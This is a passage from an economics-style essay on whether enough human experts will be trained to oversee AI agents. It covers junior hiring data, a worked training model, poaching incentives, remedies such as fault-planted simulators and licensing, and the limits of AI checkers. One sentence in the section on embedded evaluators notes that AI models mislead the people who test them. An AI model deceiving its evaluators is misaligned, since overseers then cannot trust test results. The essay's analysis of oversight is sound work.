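In *Looking for the Ladder*, Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet attribute the fall in employment among young workers in occupations exposed to AI to interest rates. Job advertisements for the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT appeared. The US central bank had just begun to raise interest rates sharply, and many exposed jobs are in industries sensitive to borrowing costs, such as finance and information technology. Almost half the fall in the number of young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023, before OpenAI sold a version of ChatGPT for large companies.

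They also argue that a general hiring freeze can look like a problem specific to young workers. Suppose an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65 and hires nobody for a year. The 25-year-olds turn 26 and nobody replaces the 22-year-olds, so the 22-to-25 group shrinks by a quarter. Older age groups stay the same size because younger colleagues age into them.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that interest rates affect overall employment but do not explain well why entry-level hiring fell so much more. In their August update, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations was about 18 percentage points for young workers. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates barely changed the gap, and it kept growing long after rates had peaked.

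Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues accounted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap halved to about 9 points and was only weakly significant. Graduates may be having a hard time for reasons unrelated to AI, or AI may be affecting them most because it does the kind of work they do. We can't tell which from these figures, and the researchers describe their results as early indicators, not estimates of what AI has caused.

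Other data show less of a problem. *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026), an analysis by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that advertisements for junior and senior roles in exposed occupations moved roughly in parallel. However, an advertisement doesn't show whether the firm hired anyone. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in unemployment among new American graduates in the summer of 2026, even after including those who wanted a job but were not looking for one. But this doesn't show that graduates are learning the work agents do. A graduate who wanted to be an accountant and now manages a café is employed without gaining expertise in accounting.

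The comparison between firms is the strongest evidence that AI plays some part, because junior employment at firms that adopted AI followed the same trend as at other firms until 2023. Even in this comparison, the fall began surprisingly soon after ChatGPT's release. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms may have stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over. If they expected too much of AI, they may start hiring again.

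Someone who couldn't get an entry-level job in 2023 will not be an expert in 2031, whether the reason was AI or interest rates. But the reason affects future hiring, since employers who cut back because borrowing was expensive should start hiring beginners again sooner than employers who no longer need the work that beginners do.

### How beginners pay for their training

Beginners rarely have the money to pay an expert to train them, and an expert can't easily enforce a promise to pay later, so beginners trade work for training. A junior lawyer reviews contracts for less than the work is worth to the firm, and the difference covers the cost of training. If AI reviews the contracts almost for free, the junior's work no longer covers that cost.

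*Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) models this bargain mathematically. Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) describes two opposing effects of AI in the model. AI raises the floor, meaning how much a junior must know to be more useful than AI, and the ceiling, meaning how much a fully trained person can produce with AI's help. The result depends on the "expertise leverage ratio", which is a fully trained person's output divided by the output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above *e*, about 2.72, training is at least as profitable for the employer as it was before AI. Below that, training gets shorter, and further advances in AI could end it.

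A simplified version shows where *e* comes from. Suppose the firm keeps everything a junior produces during training, and the junior can leave at any time and earn whatever they are then able to produce. They stay only if an expert's earnings are worth the wait. If people discount future income at a rate *r* per year, a junior with *t* years left will stay as long as they produce no more than e^(−rt) times as much as an expert. For training to last *T* years, the firm must therefore teach the junior enough at the outset to produce e^(−rT) of an expert's output, and release the rest of its knowledge gradually. Valued at the start of training, the firm's gain is

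gain = T × e^(−rT) × an expert's yearly output

Longer training gives the firm more years of cheap work, but the junior begins with less knowledge and produces less. The firm gains most when training lasts 1/r years, where r is the annual discount rate, and the junior then starts at 1/e, or 37 per cent, of an expert's output. With a discount rate of 10 per cent, training lasts ten years and is worth 3.7 years of an expert's output to the firm.

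| Output AI can match, as a share of an expert's | Leverage ratio | Length of training | Firm's gain, in years of an expert's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37% or less | 2.72 or more | 10 years | 3.7 |
| 50% | 2 | 6.9 years | 3.5 |
| 80% | 1.25 | 2.2 years | 1.8 |

The firm loses little just below the threshold, but its gain from training a junior halves by the time AI matches 80 per cent of an expert's output. If teaching the junior costs more than the remaining gain, the firm stops hiring juniors. AI can also support training by making experts more productive. If AI matches half of what an expert used to produce but doubles what the expert can produce now, the ratio of the expert's output to the AI's is 4 and training is safe.

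The simplified version assumes that a firm can teach as fast as it likes, so juniors lose nothing when training shrinks from ten years to two. This is unrealistic for skills that take practice, such as the habit of looking for harm. A firm may also underestimate the ceiling for an overseer, because much of an overseer's contribution is preventing losses, and prevented losses don't appear in the accounts.

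Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, adds that the supply of expertise can decline even if the number of entry-level jobs doesn't. In Ide's model, beginners learn by working beside an expert and end up as skilled as that expert. When AI takes over some of the beginners' work, the best experts need fewer of them. The other beginners work with less skilled experts, learn less, and later pass on less. Output rises at first, but the best methods spread more slowly.

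AI could instead save the best experts so much time that they take on more projects and more beginners, which would spread knowledge faster. Ide thinks the early evidence fits the first outcome better, but acknowledges there is little direct evidence on where displaced beginners go. Researchers would therefore have to find out whom juniors work with, as well as how many junior jobs there are, to tell whether the next generation of overseers is learning its trade.

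### Why firms leave training to others

The economist Gary Becker explained that firms seldom pay for training in skills that are useful elsewhere, because a competitor can hire the person once the training is over. A firm that needs overseers may have the same reason not to train them. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* observes that law firms avoided the problem by billing clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer's contract reviews, which recovered the cost of training before the lawyer could leave.

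Suppose the heater firm spends €30,000 teaching a junior to recognise the risks in handling customer data. The junior is then worth €10,000 a year more to any firm with a customer database. A competitor that spent nothing on training can offer €9,000 more in salary and still gain €1,000 a year. If the heater firm matches the offer, it also gains only €1,000 a year and needs 30 years to recover the training cost.

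Firms have more reason to teach what is useful only to them, such as which of their customers share an email address. Knowledge of how data losses happen is useful almost everywhere, so firms are more likely to neglect it. Firms also don't suffer all the harm from an unsafe plan, since customers lose their belongings if a thief gets their door codes.

Junior hiring might eventually recover on its own. *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations* (Friebel, Huang and colleagues, 2026) models firms whose juniors gradually become seniors. When AI makes workers much more productive, firms stop hiring juniors for a time, which leads to a shortage of seniors and then a surge in junior hiring. In the long run, the ratio of juniors to seniors returns to its original level, unless AI also helps juniors learn faster, in which case firms permanently need fewer juniors for each senior.

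This is a reasonable answer to the fear that entry-level jobs will disappear for good, but the recovery comes too late for what the researchers call a "lost cohort" of juniors who arrive during the freeze. The recovery also depends on firms noticing the shortage. Work piles up when a firm lacks seniors, but it may go faster when a firm lacks dual experts, because fewer people object to the agent's plans. The firm may then not notice the shortage until one of those plans causes serious harm.

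### Ways to keep up the supply

The table compares six ways to train overseers or maintain their skills.

| Remedy | Main cost | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Paid preceptorships | Experts' time | Professional opinion, and long use in nursing |
| Regular practice without AI | Some of the time AI saves | A trial with novice programmers, and the example of pilots |
| Simulators with planted faults | Writing realistic cases and keeping them up to date | Short experiments in which people improved after feedback |
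| Required minimum practice | Practice time and record-keeping | Long use in aviation and radiology |
| Rotation through incident response | Months away from the usual job | A link between repairing vulnerabilities and missing fewer of them |
| Licensing | Exams, and fewer people who may oversee | Use in other hazardous work |

In *Redefining the Software Engineering Profession for AI*, Russinovich and Hanselman, both senior figures at Microsoft, argue that coding agents speed up experienced programmers but slow down beginners, who can't yet direct or check an agent's work. This gives companies an incentive to "hire seniors, automate juniors". Russinovich and Hanselman want companies to keep hiring beginners and train them through preceptorships, in which a beginner works beside an experienced colleague whose job includes teaching. They also want AI systems to turn daily work into lessons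 by recording the reasoning behind decisions and exposing misunderstandings.

InfoQ's *Microsoft's Russinovich and Hanselman Warn AI Is Hollowing out the Junior Developer Pipeline* (2026) describes their article as an opinion piece, and LeadDev notes that pairing juniors with senior preceptors may slow development at first. A senior who spends half a day a week with each of three juniors gives up 30 per cent of the working week. In return, the juniors regain some of the conversation with experienced colleagues that they lose when they ask AI instead. But a preceptor who knows only the domain can teach only that, so future overseers also need time with someone who investigates failures.

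Practice without AI costs less and can begin at once. The World Economic Forum's article on oversight recommends making it a requirement for organisations, just as pilots must regularly fly without autopilot. Merging records by hand one day a month would take about a twentieth of the records manager's time. The manager could practise on old records whose correct merges the firm already knows, and get immediate feedback. This would mainly maintain domain knowledge, because merging records doesn't teach anyone how thieves use a customer list.

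Simulators can teach domain, risk and agent knowledge together, and they make up for the rarity of unsafe plans in real work. An overseer who encounters one unsafe plan a week sees about 50 a year. A weekly session of ten test plans, half of them unsafe, would add about 250 a year, and the overseer would learn the correct answer for each plan. Li and colleagues built the HAT-Lab platform so that other researchers can add new tasks, attacks and AI models, which should make it easier to keep such exercises current.

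The evidence for simulators is promising but limited. People fixed more silent defects in code after seeing their first results, but nobody checked whether the improvement lasted for months. Overseers who get used to a simulator in which half the plans are unsafe may raise too many alarms at work. Some sessions should therefore contain mostly or only sound plans.

Aviation and radiology set minimum amounts of practice. In the United States, pilots may not carry passengers unless they have made three take-offs and three landings in the past 90 days, and doctors who interpret mammograms must read at least 960 every two years. A similar rule for overseers would have to specify what counts as practice. If it counted approved plans, an overseer could meet it by approving several hundred without checking them. In the Chromium OS study, reviewers who had taken part in more reviews were more likely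 to miss security flaws. A better rule would count plans that the overseer judged correctly in a test, or jobs that the overseer did without the agent.

Rotation through incident response is the most direct way to turn domain experts into dual experts. The closest evidence on how people acquire risk knowledge is the Chromium browser study, which linked helping to fix vulnerabilities with missing fewer of them later. A six-month rotation takes a domain expert away from normal work for far less time than the eight years needed to train a new one. A small firm may have too few incidents for this, and might have to send its records manager to a company that investigates data losses for many clients.

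Licensing would allow only people who had passed a test to oversee certain kinds of agent. This could raise their pay and persuade more people to serve a second apprenticeship. The World Economic Forum's article suggests that the rules should require a demonstrated ability to override an AI system, and a practical exam with planted faults could test whether candidates know when to do so. But licensing would not train anyone, so if the law required 300 licensed overseers when only 150 people were good enough, either some agents would go unused or the exam would become easier. Licences would also help competitors identify people worth poaching.

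Most of these remedies need funding that doesn't depend on the employer keeping the trainee. Kellogg Insight mentions government grants and loans, or contracts in which trainees accept lower pay for a long period after training, but warns that both have significant costs. A levy on every firm that uses agents, with the money used to reimburse those that train overseers, would reduce the advantage of poaching. Britain has charged large employers an apprenticeship levy since 2017.

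Rayo would rather improve education, so that graduates start out more useful than AI alone, and recommends teaching broad principles that would help people direct AI and judge its output. This is sensible for domain knowledge, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may most easily replace written, standardised knowledge, which is much of what universities teach. Universities may therefore also have to offer more supervised practice, which costs more than lectures.

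### Evaluators inside AI companies

AI companies have begun to need a new kind of overseer. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff members of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, access similar to that of its own employees. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) that it had agreements with four outside organisations, including METR, to place assessors inside the company.

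These evaluators have to understand how AI research is done, how that research could cause harm, and how AI models mislead the people who test them. There are few such evaluators so far, but the supply can't grow quickly. In the invented occupation with 150 dual experts, 15 new evaluator posts would take a tenth of the experts away from other work, and replacing them would take at least eight years. If the AI companies agreed, evaluators' employers could partly ease the shortage by sending a less experienced colleague with each expert. The colleague would see failures that few people outside those companies encounter.

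### Whether AI checkers will make the shortage harmless

Some of this effort may be unnecessary if other AI systems can check agents' plans. These systems don't get tired, can read every plan, and can work in parallel. They wouldn't need to be very accurate to outperform human overseers, since experts in the teaching-video study caught only 44 per cent of the altered scores they reviewed.

Suppose an AI checker reads 1,000 plans, of which 10 are unsafe. It flags nine of the unsafe plans and 20 of the safe ones, and passes these 29 to a human. The human has 97 per cent fewer plans to read, and nearly a third of the 29 are unsafe, so staying alert is easier. If checkers became this good, an occupation could manage with far fewer overseers, and a fall from 150 dual experts to 75 might do no harm.

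However, no human reads the tenth unsafe plan. Somebody has to examine plans the checker has approved to find out what it misses. An overseer who reads a random 5 per cent of those 971 plans reads about 49, and has a 5 per cent chance of reading the unsafe one. Recognising it may also take more expertise than recognising the other nine, because a good checker has already missed it. The firm can't rely on a second AI system to find it if both systems learned from similar material and overlook the same dangers.

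Somebody also has to verify that the checker catches nine unsafe plans in ten. This takes a large collection of plans that dual experts have correctly sorted into safe and unsafe, with new kinds of plan added as agents change. Better checkers would therefore reduce the number of overseers needed for routine reading but would leave the hardest judgements to people.

Firms that cut training now are betting that checkers will be good enough before today's experts retire. If the checkers aren't good enough by then, these firms will need at least eight years to produce new experts, with fewer experienced people left to teach them. Firms that keep training people risk spending money on expertise they need less than they expected.
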